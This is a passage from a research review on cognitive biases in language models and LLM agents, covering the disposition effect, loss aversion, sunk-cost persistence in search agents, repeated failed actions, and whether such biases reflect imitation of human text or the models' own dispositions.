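Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, had earlier run nearly the same market for 30 periods with six models and compared it with 19 markets of human traders. People in this kind of experiment often push the price far above 14 before it crashes. The root mean squared gap between the average human price and 14 was about 21 units, compared with less than 1 for markets of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 produced much smaller bubbles than the human traders, with gaps of about 5 and 4.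 Gemini 1.5 Pro kept the price well below 14 for a time, which none of the human markets did.

Copies of a model also ended with more similar amounts of money than people did. Henning and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use models in place of human traders, or even to pilot experiments on them. They didn't measure the disposition effect, so their result doesn't contradict the estimates by Ouyang and Sui. A model could sell winners slightly too often even if market prices stay sensible.

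The two studies disagree about prices. In the later one, GPT-4o's market was off by about 5 units and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 4. Both studies used the same design and model names, so the difference presumably comes from the number of periods, the prompts, the model versions or chance. Market behaviour that varies this much between two similar set-ups is a poor basis for claims about a model's general character. The variation is also a problem for simulations such as the one in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a language model to generate its investors' loss-averse intentions.

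Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, report almost no disposition effect in four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the prompt described a rational investor. They measured an effect of 0.06 with that profile and 0.21 with a biased one, against a human benchmark of 1.60. However, these numbers may not be comparable. The benchmark must be a ratio between the shares of gains and losses sold, where 1 means no bias, because a difference between two shares can't exceed 1. If 0.06 is also a ratio, the models showed a strong reverse effect, selling losers far more readily than winners. If it is a difference, it can't be compared with 1.60. The disposition results also changed considerably when Yee and Koh split their data in half.

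They suggest that models lean towards rational answers because training texts mostly present biases as errors to avoid. Ouyang and Sui attribute the bias they found to training texts full of human investors' behaviour. Finance writing contains both warnings about biases and examples of them, so imitation could account for either a disposition effect or its absence, and neither result is good evidence of imitation. An experimenter could test for imitation by posing the same problem in financial terms and in terms that no textbook uses, such as tokens in an invented game.

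Agents trading real money showed a different problem in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed two live systems that traded cryptocurrencies and related contracts between February and August 2026. In the first 24 hours, 43.2 per cent of positions were ahead by at least 3 per cent at some point, but 49.3 per cent of those closed at a loss. A simple mechanical rule for closing positions would have earned an extra 0.39 per cent per position. These agents often held winners until they became losers, whereas people with the disposition effect sell winners too early. The agents may have timed their sales badly in volatile markets, regardless of purchase price. The figures can't rule this out because they don't compare what agents did with the same asset after different purchase prices.

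### Traders with an assigned loss aversion

In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) had 32 agents trade five real shares at their 2024 prices for a full year, and gave half of the agents a loss-averse profile. Every ten trading days, each agent could keep its trading style or switch between following price trends and judging company accounts. An agent scored higher for loss aversion if it kept its style after its returns had fallen, and the score rose with the size of the fall.

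Loss-averse agents scored higher with all four models. A randomly chosen loss-averse agent outscored a randomly chosen agent from the other half 84 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 76 to 79 per cent of the time with the other three models, counting each tie as half a win.

But the agents' profile included instructions to take profits early, to hold or add to losing positions, and to postpone major switches after losses. The last instruction nearly describes what the score measures. The result shows that the models followed instructions over a long simulation, but gives little evidence of what they would do without them. Even following the instructions wasn't guaranteed, since the same models mostly failed to show the other traits in their profiles, such as following the majority.

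Li and colleagues also removed the profiles from GPT-4o-mini's agents and split the agents into two random groups, which scored about the same. This shows that the score doesn't produce differences by accident. It doesn't show that the model lacks loss aversion of its own, because two random groups would score alike even if every agent were strongly loss-averse. Testing for the model's own loss aversion would require giving an agent without a profile the same choice after a loss and after a gain.

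### Losses left open and losses settled

The disposition effect is about which positions investors close, while the realization effect is about how much risk people take next. Imas found that people took more risk after a paper loss and less after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett tested 25 models on short gambling scenarios. The 11 conditions described gains and losses of several sizes, some still on paper and some settled. The model chose a wager for the next session, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and how risky a slot machine to play, on a scale from 1 to 5.

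The models' answers depended on the scenario, but differently from people's. Larger settled losses led to larger wagers instead of smaller ones. Large paper losses also raised wagers, as they do in people, but small paper losses lowered them. After paper gains, the models wagered less but chose riskier machines, so the two measures of risk-taking moved in opposite directions.

The comparison with people is less direct than it looks because Walsh and Barkett measured each settled loss against a small settled loss, and each paper outcome against breaking even on paper. Their estimates therefore show that wagers grew with the size of a settled loss, but not whether settling a loss led the models to wager more than leaving the same loss open. The estimates also pool all 25 models, which may have behaved differently.

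In these scenarios, only the wording makes an account open or closed, because the model never placed the earlier bets and no money moved. A trading simulation could make the difference real. Suppose a model buys a share at $130 and the price falls to $100. In half of the runs, the software sells the share and offers to sell it back for $100 with no fee. In the other half, the model still holds the share and may sell it for $100. Both groups of runs offer a choice between the share and $100 in cash, but only the sale settles the loss. If the model ends up with the share less often after the sale, it shows a realization effect, although it may also just be leaving things as they are. Runs with a purchase price of $100 would measure that tendency.

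Walsh and Barkett then examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. As the model processes text, each layer adds to the values in a long list of numbers and passes the list to the next layer. They recorded this list at layer 18 for 756 pairs of prompts, one with an open account and one with a closed account. They then subtracted the average for open accounts from the average for closed ones to get a direction, a pattern of numbers that should be stronger when an account is closed.

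The direction worked well as a detector. The closed version scored higher on it in 91 per cent of 756 new pairs, and in 81 per cent of 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment choice. In a small set of prompts that a DeepSeek model wrote, the closed version scored higher in 26 of 28 pairs and 9 of 12.

Prompts with higher scores were followed by larger wagers overall, but this link almost disappeared once Walsh and Barkett controlled for the kind of prompt. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the difference in score and the difference in wager was 0.07.

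The researchers tested whether the pattern affected risk-taking by adding it to the model's internal numbers at several strengths, or subtracting it, while the model answered. If the pattern controlled risk-taking, adding and subtracting it should have moved wagers in opposite directions. Instead, the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs in every case, and the median change was zero. About a quarter of the answers were unusable, partly because altering the internal numbers disrupted the format of the replies.

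Gemma may not have made much use of the distinction between open and closed accounts. Asked whether an account was open or closed, it answered correctly for 86 per cent of open accounts but only 17 per cent of closed ones, because it usually answered "open". Adding the pattern raised the share of "closed" answers from 14 to 20 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 12. Some of these prompts repeated the instruction by mistake, so the figures are rough. They suggest that the pattern slightly influences what Gemma says about the account, though it has no clear influence on how much Gemma bets. Walsh and Barkett changed only one layer of one small model, and changing several layers, or changing a larger model, might still affect bets.

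## Agents that continue a failing line of work

Agents sometimes stay with an approach long after it has stopped producing results. They may persist because of the effort already spent, as in the sunk-cost effect, but a long transcript might also make a model slower to change course, whatever the transcript contains. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tried to separate these explanations by giving agents a history of either ten wasted searches or ten irrelevant ones.

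### A dead end written into the transcript

The agents answered questions by searching a small collection of short documents about invented people and events, so they could not answer from memory. One question was which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer. The first connects the curator with a delegation, the second names her as Dagny Hollman, the third mentions that she left to start an organisation, and the fourth gives its name, Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail leads from the Trials' organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and then to Meridian Analytics, which is unrelated to the answer.

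Xiao and Yu prefilled the agent's transcript with 0, 2, 5 or 10 searches along the committee's trail, formatted as the agent's own tool calls and results. In a closing message, they told the agent to continue where it had left off and then answer. The agent always had 12 calls of its own for searching and opening documents, however long the prefilled history. As a control, they used a history of ten searches about people and organisations unconnected with the question, with the same number of results per search as the ten-search trail and almost the same length.

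By Xiao and Yu's definition, an agent switched if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the path to the answer. Let p₀ be the share of runs with a switch when there is no history, p_N the share after the neutral history, and p_D the share after ten dead-end searches. The total fall in switching then splits exactly into two parts:

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

The difference p₀ − p_N is the effect of having any long history, and p_N − p_D is the effect of the dead end. Qwen3-Next, an Alibaba model, switched in 100 per cent of runs with no history (p₀), 87 per cent after the neutral history (p_N) and 23.5 per cent after the dead end (p_D). Having a long history therefore accounted for 13 points of the 76.5-point fall, and the dead end accounted for the other 63.5.

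All nine models switched in every run when they had no history.

| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead end | Fall due to the dead end (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 | 55.3 to 70.1 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 | 12.4 to 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 | 10.3 to 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 | 4.4 to 12.6 |
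| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 | 4.0 to 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 | 3.3 to 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 | 2.1 to 9.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 | 0.9 to 7.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | −1.9 to 1.9 |

For every model except Qwen3-Next, the neutral history made no difference, so length alone can't explain why seven of them switched less after a dead end. Opus 5 persisted more often than the smaller Haiku 4.5, so the effect doesn't reliably shrink with capability.

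The measure is lenient, because an agent could spend ten calls on the committee's trail, run one good search and still count as having switched. MiniMax's 100 per cent therefore doesn't show that it changed course quickly. Counting the calls before the first good search would show how long each agent took to switch. The measure would also count an agent as not having switched if it answered "Meridian Analytics" at once, without searching. That would be a mistake, but a different one from continuing a failing search.

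It is also unclear whether the agents were responding to the effort already spent. Most of Qwen3-Next's fall came after only two prefilled searches, a small investment. Xiao and Yu knew that the committee's trail was a dead end, but the agent saw only a series of plausible documents about the right event. The neutral searches gave it nothing to follow. An agent might therefore stay on the trail because it looked promising, and the instruction to continue from where it had left off would encourage this. To test for an effect of effort, an experimenter could show the agent that the trail has failed and vary the number of searches that came before. For instance, a document could state that the committee had no part in choosing the curator.

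### Whether the agent did the work itself

One explanation of escalation in people is self-justification, in which someone continues a failing course to avoid admitting that they were wrong to choose it. This would explain why Staw's students favoured failing divisions that they had picked themselves. Xiao and Yu tested for this by giving the model a summary of the dead-end searches, one line per step, introduced either as "the work you have done so far on this question" or as the notes of a previous assistant.

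None of the ten models showed a detectable difference in how often they switched when the summary called the work their own rather than someone else's. If models continued in order to defend their own work, they should have switched less often when it was described as theirs. For eight of the models, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points either way. Qwen3-Next came closest to showing an effect, but it switched 8 points less often when the work was someone else's, the opposite of what defending its own work would predict. That difference narrowly missed significance in Xiao and Yu's test (p = 0.056), even before they adjusted for the number of models. If the difference is real, the model may have treated another assistant's notes as advice.

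This agrees with the first experiment by Barkett and colleagues, in which o4-mini gave slightly less money to a failing division when it had chosen the division itself. Together, the two results make it unlikely that models persist in order to justify their earlier choices.

However, the models showed little persistence in the ownership test. For Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate and interval are identical to those for comparisons in which a model switched in every run of both conditions. These three models probably always switched after reading a summary, whoever had done the work, so there was no persistence for an ownership label to increase. A stronger test would present the same ten searches either as the agent's own tool calls, which did reduce switching, or as a log of another agent's calls.

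### Dead ends that agents followed themselves

In a further experiment, which Xiao and Yu call exploratory, the search tool favoured dead-end documents for the agent's first five searches and then worked normally. They prefilled nothing and gave the agent 12 calls in total.

Many runs ended before a sixth search. Opus 5 reached the sixth search in 99.5 per cent of its runs and then switched in 85 per cent of those. Haiku 4.5 reached it in 39 per cent and switched in about half of those. Qwen3-Next reached it in only 25 of 200 runs, but switched in 24 of them.

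The last result looks very different from Qwen3-Next's 23.5 per cent after a prefilled dead end, but the 25 runs are a selected group. An agent that goes on to a sixth search may already be treating its findings as unreliable, while one that accepts its findings answers and stops. The agents also had at most seven calls left after the rigged searches, compared with 12 in the prefilled version.

The experiment had no control group whose first five searches returned neutral documents, so a low switching rate could come from the dead end, from having fewer calls left, or from the agents' usual tendency to answer early. With that control, this would be the better experiment, because the agents would have written their own queries and reasoning.

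### Abandoning a half-full net

A fishing game has a best choice in every round, whereas nobody can say exactly how long an agent should have stayed on the committee's trail. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) took the game from earlier research on persistence in people and gave a text version to five models, with 40 runs per model.

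The player has 300 rounds to fill as many nets as possible. Each round offers some crab, some octopus and some fish, and the player takes one of the three. A net can hold only one kind of animal, so switching to another kind empties it. The amounts offered change gradually from round to round and sometimes jump.

Suppose a player must fill a net with 33 animals of one kind and already has 20 crabs, and each round now offers 2 crabs or 6 fish. Finishing with crabs takes seven more rounds and starting again with fish takes six, so the player should throw the crabs away. If each round offers only 4 fish, starting again takes nine rounds, so the player should continue with crabs. The 20 crabs aren't strictly a sunk cost, because they reduce the work still to do.

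For each round, Molinaro and colleagues used a planning program to estimate how much the player would gain by abandoning the current net. The indifference point is the estimated gain at which a player is equally likely to abandon the net or keep it. For a perfect player it is zero. A positive value means the player stays too long, and a negative value means the player leaves too soon.

| Player | Average indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative after leaving |
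|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to estimate | Fewer than people | Too few switches to estimate |

People stayed too long, and so did four of the five models. Sonnet 4.5 changed to another animal in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each. The game shuffled the order of the offers, so the model wasn't just picking the first one listed. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, left too soon. It also often gave answers that weren't among the options, so its switching may have been partly noise.

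Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to people on all three measures, but it may have trained on the original human data, which are public. Qwen3 32B's indifference point was similar to people's, but it filled fewer nets because it chose worse after leaving.

A player that keeps making the same choice may be right to do so. In the main experiment of the same paper, players chose which of six potions to brew and had to discover the recipes. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each stayed with the same potion from one trial to the next 93 per cent of the time. GPT-5 succeeded on 87 per cent of its attempts, so it had mostly found a recipe that worked and kept using it, while Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 7 per cent.

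The fishing result has several possible causes. The prompt listed every earlier round with the model's choice, so the model may have copied its own pattern, a tendency that Wan and colleagues call conversational inertia. In the potion game, cutting the visible history to as few as 12 trials barely changed which goals the models chose, though 12 identical choices may be enough for a model to copy. A model that answers without much reasoning may also fail to work out how many rounds each option needs.

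An experimenter could test the copying explanation by deleting the list of earlier rounds from the fishing prompt. The model would face almost the same decision, because a separate line gives the contents of the net and later offers drift from the current ones. If Sonnet 4.5 then abandoned more nets, the list would be responsible for the difference. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

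### Changes of direction in recorded work

Recorded runs have the advantage that their history is real, not invented by an experimenter. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents on seven competitions from Kaggle, a platform where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a task. The study used 430 public records of people's successive code versions and the records of two agent systems, each with a 12-hour limit. One was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which repeatedly edits one set of files. The other was MLEvolve, a search program that works on several candidate solutions at once.

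Yan and colleagues counted an edit as a change of direction if it altered the type of model, the data representation, the training objective or the way of checking results. People changed direction in 25 per cent of steps between versions, Codex in 9 per cent and MLEvolve in 58 per cent.

Both agent systems used the same language model, GPT-5.4 mini, so much of the difference between 9 and 58 per cent must come from the software around the model. Neither figure describes a tendency of the model itself.

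The rates also depend on how finely each record divides the work. One Codex run had 1,017 steps and changed direction in 2.1 per cent of them, or about 21 times in 12 hours. A typical human record has 20 versions, often spread over weeks, and a 25 per cent rate gives about five changes of direction. The per-step rate suggests that Codex is more likely than people to stick with its approach, but in that run it changed direction more times than a typical person did.

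The Codex figure is also fragile because it depends on how the runs are weighted. Pooling all the steps gives 2.8 per cent, while averaging the ten runs equally gives about 13 per cent. The rate was between 2 and 5 per cent in the five runs with more than 90 steps, around 60 per cent in two runs of seven and eight steps, and zero in two even shorter runs. However, when Yan and colleagues compared versions whose code was in the same state, Codex still changed direction only about a third as often as people.

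More changes aren't necessarily better. Yan and colleagues scored each of the three steps after a change as +1 for an improvement and −1 for a decline. People averaged +0.089, while MLEvolve averaged −0.008, so its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Codex rarely changed, but gained about as much as people when it did. It might benefit from changing more often, or it may have changed only when the case for doing so was unusually strong.

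People also went back to approaches they had dropped. Among the stronger competitors, 9 per cent of eligible versions did this, and 78 per cent of those returns led to a better score than the version they went back to. Codex returned once in 658 eligible versions, and MLEvolve never did in 344. Codex recovered from 89 per cent of falls in its score, compared with 79 per cent for strong competitors, but it did so by adjusting its current solution. Yan and colleagues attribute the missing returns to memory, since Codex had no searchable record of its earlier versions. If they are right, the missing returns don't show that Codex preferred to stay with its current approach.

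Some of this behaviour is easy to change with instructions. Codex often adjusted the weights in a combination of models without adding a new model, which didn't improve its score. When Yan and colleagues gave it about a page of advice drawn from human practice, repeated every 30 minutes, it made these adjustments about a fifth as often. Its scores improved in five of the seven competitions and changed only within noise in the other two. Reminders on the same schedule without the advice didn't help.

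None of these comparisons varies the agent's past while keeping its situation fixed. People had more time and could do work that never appeared in a public version, so Yan and colleagues treat them as a reference, not a control group. The data can show that Codex seldom leaves its current approach, but not whether it would leave more readily if it had spent less time on that approach.

### Repeated failures

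An agent that makes the same failed move again and again looks like the clearest case of persistence. Many logs contain such loops:

- *TIDE* (2026) reports that loops made up 32 per cent of the behaviour of a small Qwen3 model in a simple navigation game, and that larger models in the same family looped less.
- *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) found that 21 per cent of one web agent's actions were repeats. The figure was 19 per cent for another agent that wrote out its whole plan in advance.
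- In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), an agent repeated steps in 159 of 334 tasks and failed 135 of those 159. The same model had picked the right tool in all 200 of a set of separate questions.

An agent can keep repeating a failed action even if its past has no effect on its choices. Suppose a drawer is jammed, and an agent that has just entered the room tries it 60 per cent of the time. Pulling the handle changes nothing in the room, so an agent that ignores its past will try again 60 per cent of the time. An agent that learns from the failure might try again 10 per cent of the time, and one that copies its earlier output might do so 80 per cent of the time. Logs from all three will sometimes show several failed pulls in a row.

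Only the agent that copies its earlier actions is more likely to pull the handle because it has done so before. The agent that ignores its past satisfies separability, at least for this choice, and that is why it wastes its time. To tell the three agents apart, an experimenter also has to give the model the same room without the earlier attempts, which is how the 60 per cent is measured.

In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model tried to open a mechanical puzzle by moving its joints, and a failed attempt left the puzzle unchanged. Runs with more noise in the model's perception of the puzzle had fewer loops. This fits an agent led by what it currently sees, because noise makes the same state look slightly different each time, which may be enough to prompt a different move. But the finding is only an association, and noise could reduce loops in other ways.

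In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), agents using small language models solved 42 per cent of their tasks. Of their failed actions, 31 per cent were exact copies of a call that had already failed in the same run. Telling the model not to repeat itself did not reduce this, but software that stopped the model from writing the same failed call again cut the share to 8 per cent.

Agents repeated a failed call more often when the failure was deleted from the transcript than when it was left in, so they did learn something from seeing it. Yet changes that targeted the text of the failed call led to less repetition than leaving the record unchanged, which suggests that seeing the text also invites copying. If both effects are present, a count of loops measures only their net result.

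*DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated call that returns the same result. It found that loops persisted even when the agent kept a summary designed to preserve its past actions, so forgetting isn't a sufficient explanation either.

In some logs, the repetition comes from the program that calls the model rather than from the model's choices. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 faults in 47 of them that could cause endless loops. In a typical case, the program keeps calling the model until it gets an answer in the right format, with no limit on the number of attempts. Other programs cut loops short. The two web agents, for example, stopped automatically after repeating an action more than three times on the same page, so their logs can't show how long the model would have continued.

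In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) freeze recorded agent runs just before a decision and ask models for the next action, so many models can be tested from the same position. Some of these runs contain many repeated or failed actions. Pairing each of those cases with a copy that shows the same page or file without the repetitions would help test whether the repetitions affect the model's choice.

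### Wasted work and reasonable attempts

Counting wasted output has a similar problem, because a failed attempt may have been worth making. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, used a language model to mark everything in agents' records that the agents could have left out without losing useful work. The agents used six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and about 18 per cent of their output was waste by this standard.

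Zeng and colleagues separated strict waste, such as restating a plan or reading an unchanged file twice, from detours. A detour is work that looked reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary. Detours were the largest category for almost every model. An observer who counts every detour as persistence in a failing approach is judging the agent by information it didn't have.

They also tested how much the strict waste affected what the agent did next. For a sample of turns, they used Kimi K3, a model whose full reasoning is visible, to generate 16 next actions from the original transcript and 16 from a copy without the marked passages. On software tasks, the two sets differed significantly in 3 per cent of turns, no more than chance would produce at their 5 per cent threshold. On tasks that required many unfamiliar tools, they differed in 10.5 per cent. Deleting all the earlier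 reasoning changed the next actions in 25 per cent of turns on software tasks and 38 per cent on the many-tool tasks, so the rest of the reasoning did affect what the agent did next.

The same method could be used to test for sunk-cost effects. Zeng and colleagues deleted only strict waste in these tests. An experimenter could instead delete a failed detour from the record and compare the agent's next action with and without the deletion. This would show whether the record of the attempt made the agent more or less likely to continue the detour. The experimenter would also have to undo any changes the detour had made to files, so that the agent faced the same task in both cases.

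In one experiment, they removed internet access from agents working on software tasks. The agents often kept trying to install packages or looked for other ways to reach the missing resources. Their output grew, but the judge marked a smaller share of it as waste, because each retry looked reasonable by itself even though the run as a whole was hopeless.

Whether a retry is reasonable depends on how many attempts have already failed. Suppose an agent thinks the network is equally likely to be unreliable, so that each attempt works half the time, or permanently down. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt works is 0.5 / (2ⁿ + 1). It starts at 25 per cent and falls to 17, 10, 5.6 and then 2.9 per cent. If success is worth $20 and each attempt costs $1, the agent should keep trying while the chance is above 5 per cent, so it should stop after four failed attempts.

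The best policy in this case depends on the past, because the failures are evidence about the network. Under this policy, the decision to stop doesn't depend on the resources spent on the four attempts or on the agent's responsibility for them. An agent that stops after one failure gives up too early, and one that is still trying after 20 has ignored the evidence in its transcript. If the agent loses the record of its failures, it will start over and make another four attempts.

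## Whether the biases are imitation of people or dispositions of the model

A model that raises its bets after losing, or keeps following a dead end, behaves as people often do. The resemblance could arise in at least four ways:

- Recall. The model recognises a famous experiment and gives the answer that textbooks report.
- Acting. The prompt suggests a character, such as a gambler or a volunteer in a study, and the model writes what that character would do. The finance executive with stock options in a failing division may be an example.
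- Language. People's habits of choice run through the way they write about games, money and work, so a story in similar words leads the model to a similar choice.
- Disposition. Training left the model with a tendency of its own, which it shows whatever the story is and which need not look human.

The two explanations overlap, since a disposition may have begun as imitation of human writing. But they predict different results when an experimenter changes the prompt.

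| Change to the prompt | Recall | Acting | Language | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the experiment | Stronger effect | Stronger effect if the name suggests a role | Little change | Little change |
| Replace the textbook story with an invented one | Effect mostly disappears | Little change | Little change if the wording is similar | Little change |
| Assign a different character | Little change | Effect follows the character | Some change | Little change |
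| Tell the same story in other words | Weaker effect | Little change | Effect may change a lot | Little change |

### Naming the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) made the first three of these changes in a set of tests called PsyAgentBench. The prompt either named the psychology experiment or presented the same task as routine work. The task used either its textbook content or invented content with the same structure. The system prompt either included no persona or described an agreeable or disagreeable person in one sentence. Most of the tests used only gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

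The conformity test copies an experiment by Solomon Asch, in which people say which of three lines matches another after several actors have given the same wrong answer. Bose wrote the actors' answers into the transcript. Without a persona, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt named Asch's experiment, the model followed the group in 83.3 per cent of trials with lines and 39.2 per cent of trials with invented strings of symbols. Two Llama models followed the group in less than 1 per cent of trials in every version.

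People follow the group only about 37 per cent of the time, so the model wasn't reproducing the textbook figure. When it conformed, it stated the correct answer and then overrode it, which looks more like acting. But the experiment's name includes the word "conformity", which the model may have taken as an instruction. Bose has not yet tried giving the same task the name of a different experiment, which would help to separate these explanations.

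The origin of a bias may also differ between models. With the experiment named and the agreeable persona added, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46.2 per cent of trials with lines but only 3.8 per cent with symbols, as expected if it was recalling the experiment. The rates for gpt-oss-120B were 96.7 and 85.8 per cent, so its conformity mostly carried over to symbols.

In a framing test, gpt-oss-120B chose between a sure result and a gamble, with the outcomes described as gains or as losses. People choose the sure result about 50 percentage points more often when the outcomes are described as gains. For gpt-oss-120B, the difference was 2 points when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When it did, the difference was 62 points on the textbook story and 79 on an invented one. Recall of the textbook question can't explain why the effect was larger on the invented story. The model may have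 learned the general idea that people gamble to avoid losses and applied it when the prompt named the experiment. The test used only one story of each kind, so the gap between 62 and 79 could also come from details of the stories.

The sunk-cost effect didn't appear. The model read about a project with poor prospects, with or without a sentence about earlier investment, and chose whether to continue. The sentence didn't change its rate of continuing in nine of the twelve conditions, and changed it by at most 1.9 points in the others, which is three answers out of 160. Bose puts the difference in people at about 35 points. If the model had been recalling or acting out the typical participant, it should have shown the effect when the prompt named the experiment, but it didn't. Bose also cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

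This is weaker evidence against a disposition. The scenarios said that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, and the tiny differences suggest that the model gave nearly the same answer every time. Suppose it continues 0.1 per cent of the time without earlier spending and 0.5 per cent with it. Earlier spending would then make continuing five times as likely, but 160 answers with earlier spending and 160 without could easily show no difference. A closer decision, such as whether to finish the half-built machine, would be a better test. The 35-point figure comes from earlier studies, so it doesn't show how people would answer Bose's questions.

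In another of Bose's tests, a scripted agent either did the model an unrequested favour or did nothing, and then asked for something costly. When given an agreeable persona, the model always agreed, and when given a disagreeable one, it almost never did, whether or not it had received the favour. Without a persona, the favour made agreement more likely in one version and less likely in another. One sentence in the system prompt therefore mattered far more than the history. The agreeable persona "values group harmony highly" and the disagreeable one is "comfortable disagreeing with others", so the model may have read these descriptions as instructions about what to answer, and the result isn't clear evidence of acting.

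### Whether the bias comes from the language

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, argues that models acquire prospect theory's pattern from language. He wrote new stories, so that models couldn't have read them before, and gave each story three options with the same average payoff: half a point for certain, a 50 per cent chance of one point, or a 25 per cent chance of two. One version of each story was about gains and the other about losses. Five models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered each version 25 times. The table gives the share of answers that chose the certain option.

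| Story | Loss version | Gain version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 8.0% | 88.8% |
| Border dispute | 25.2% | 67.5% |
| Border dispute, in French | 24.8% | 40.0% |
| Company merger | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| Career change | 87.2% | 41.6% |

Prospect theory predicts a lower figure for losses. The game and the border dispute fit this prediction, but there is almost no difference in the merger story, and the career story shows the reverse. Payne argues that a model repeating what it had read about prospect theory would gamble on losses in every story. He concludes that models have absorbed how people think about sport, war and work. When he gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical notation, they almost always declared the options equal. When he required them to pick one, they always took the certain option, for both gains and losses.

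However, some of the stories change more than the wording. In the championship game, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left in the loss version, but level in the gain version. A coach in a level game should take a certain lead of half a point, while a coach who is 15 points behind gains almost nothing by keeping the deficit half a point smaller. The models' answers are therefore what a coach who wants to win would choose, with no bias needed to explain them. The career answers may be sensible too, since someone whose industry is collapsing has good reason to want a guaranteed job.

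The mathematical version has a similar problem. In the solutions that Payne prints, o3 uses a linear value function, which makes options with the same average payoff equally good. If the problem statement supplied that function, it made risk neutrality part of the task, which the stories did not.

The French version is better evidence for the language account because translation doesn't change the situation. The gap between gains and losses was 42 points in English and 15 in French.

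Other researchers have fitted prospect theory directly to models' choices. The usual formula replaces the square root in the rough version used earlier with a power σ, and the 2 that made losses count double with a multiplier λ. A third number, γ, describes how the agent distorts probabilities. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, estimated all three for seven models from 35 pairs of lotteries, with 256 answers to each pair.

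The formula predicted two models' choices too poorly to meet the researchers' standard. Among the five models that met it, λ ranged from 0.01, at which losses hardly count, to 4, compared with a human estimate of 2.63. A good fit therefore doesn't imply that a model weighs losses as people do, or even that it weighs them more than gains.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely", after finding the numerical probability that each model treated as equal to each phrase. For most models, σ stayed fairly stable, but λ and γ changed much more. Larger models' estimates also changed, but less.

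These shifts are evidence against a fixed attitude to losses, but they are not conclusive. Hearing that a win is "likely" gives a person a reason for doubt that hearing "80 per cent" does not, so it may be sensible to choose differently. Wang and colleagues also turned off reasoning in the open-weight models and told the others not to calculate expected values, so their results describe quick answers.

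Payne treats the effect of wording as evidence that models have acquired prospect theory, while Wang and colleagues treat it as a reason to distrust the theory's fitted parameters. Both results make sense if models have absorbed different habits from different kinds of text. Parameters fitted to one kind of text would then predict choices poorly in another.

### What training for reasoning changes

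Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and the kind of explanation they asked for. They either stated the odds or listed past payoffs from each gamble.

Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made choices that correlated between 0.86 and 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected value. The choices of conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat correlated below 0.5 with that agent's, and were strongly affected by the order and framing of the options. Neither group chose much like people. The highest correlation between a leading model and the human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. People were also less sensitive to framing than the conversational models, so those models weren't faithfully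 copying a human bias.

Among the open-weight models, later training seems to matter more than the human text a model first learned from, at least for risky choices with stated odds. A version of Qwen2.5 7B that Alibaba trained for mathematics fell into the reasoning group, while the general version fell into the conversational group. The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B share a base model, so they learned from the same human text before their training diverged, but they also fell into different groups.

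Payne, by contrast, found no consistent difference between models that reasoned at length and models that didn't. The two results are compatible, because calculating average payoffs only settles a choice when one option has a higher average, and Payne's options all had the same average. When the averages are equal, a reasoning model may choose based on cues in the story. The $30 coin flip also has options with equal averages, so a model's choices between unequal gambles may be a poor predictor of how it would bet after a loss.

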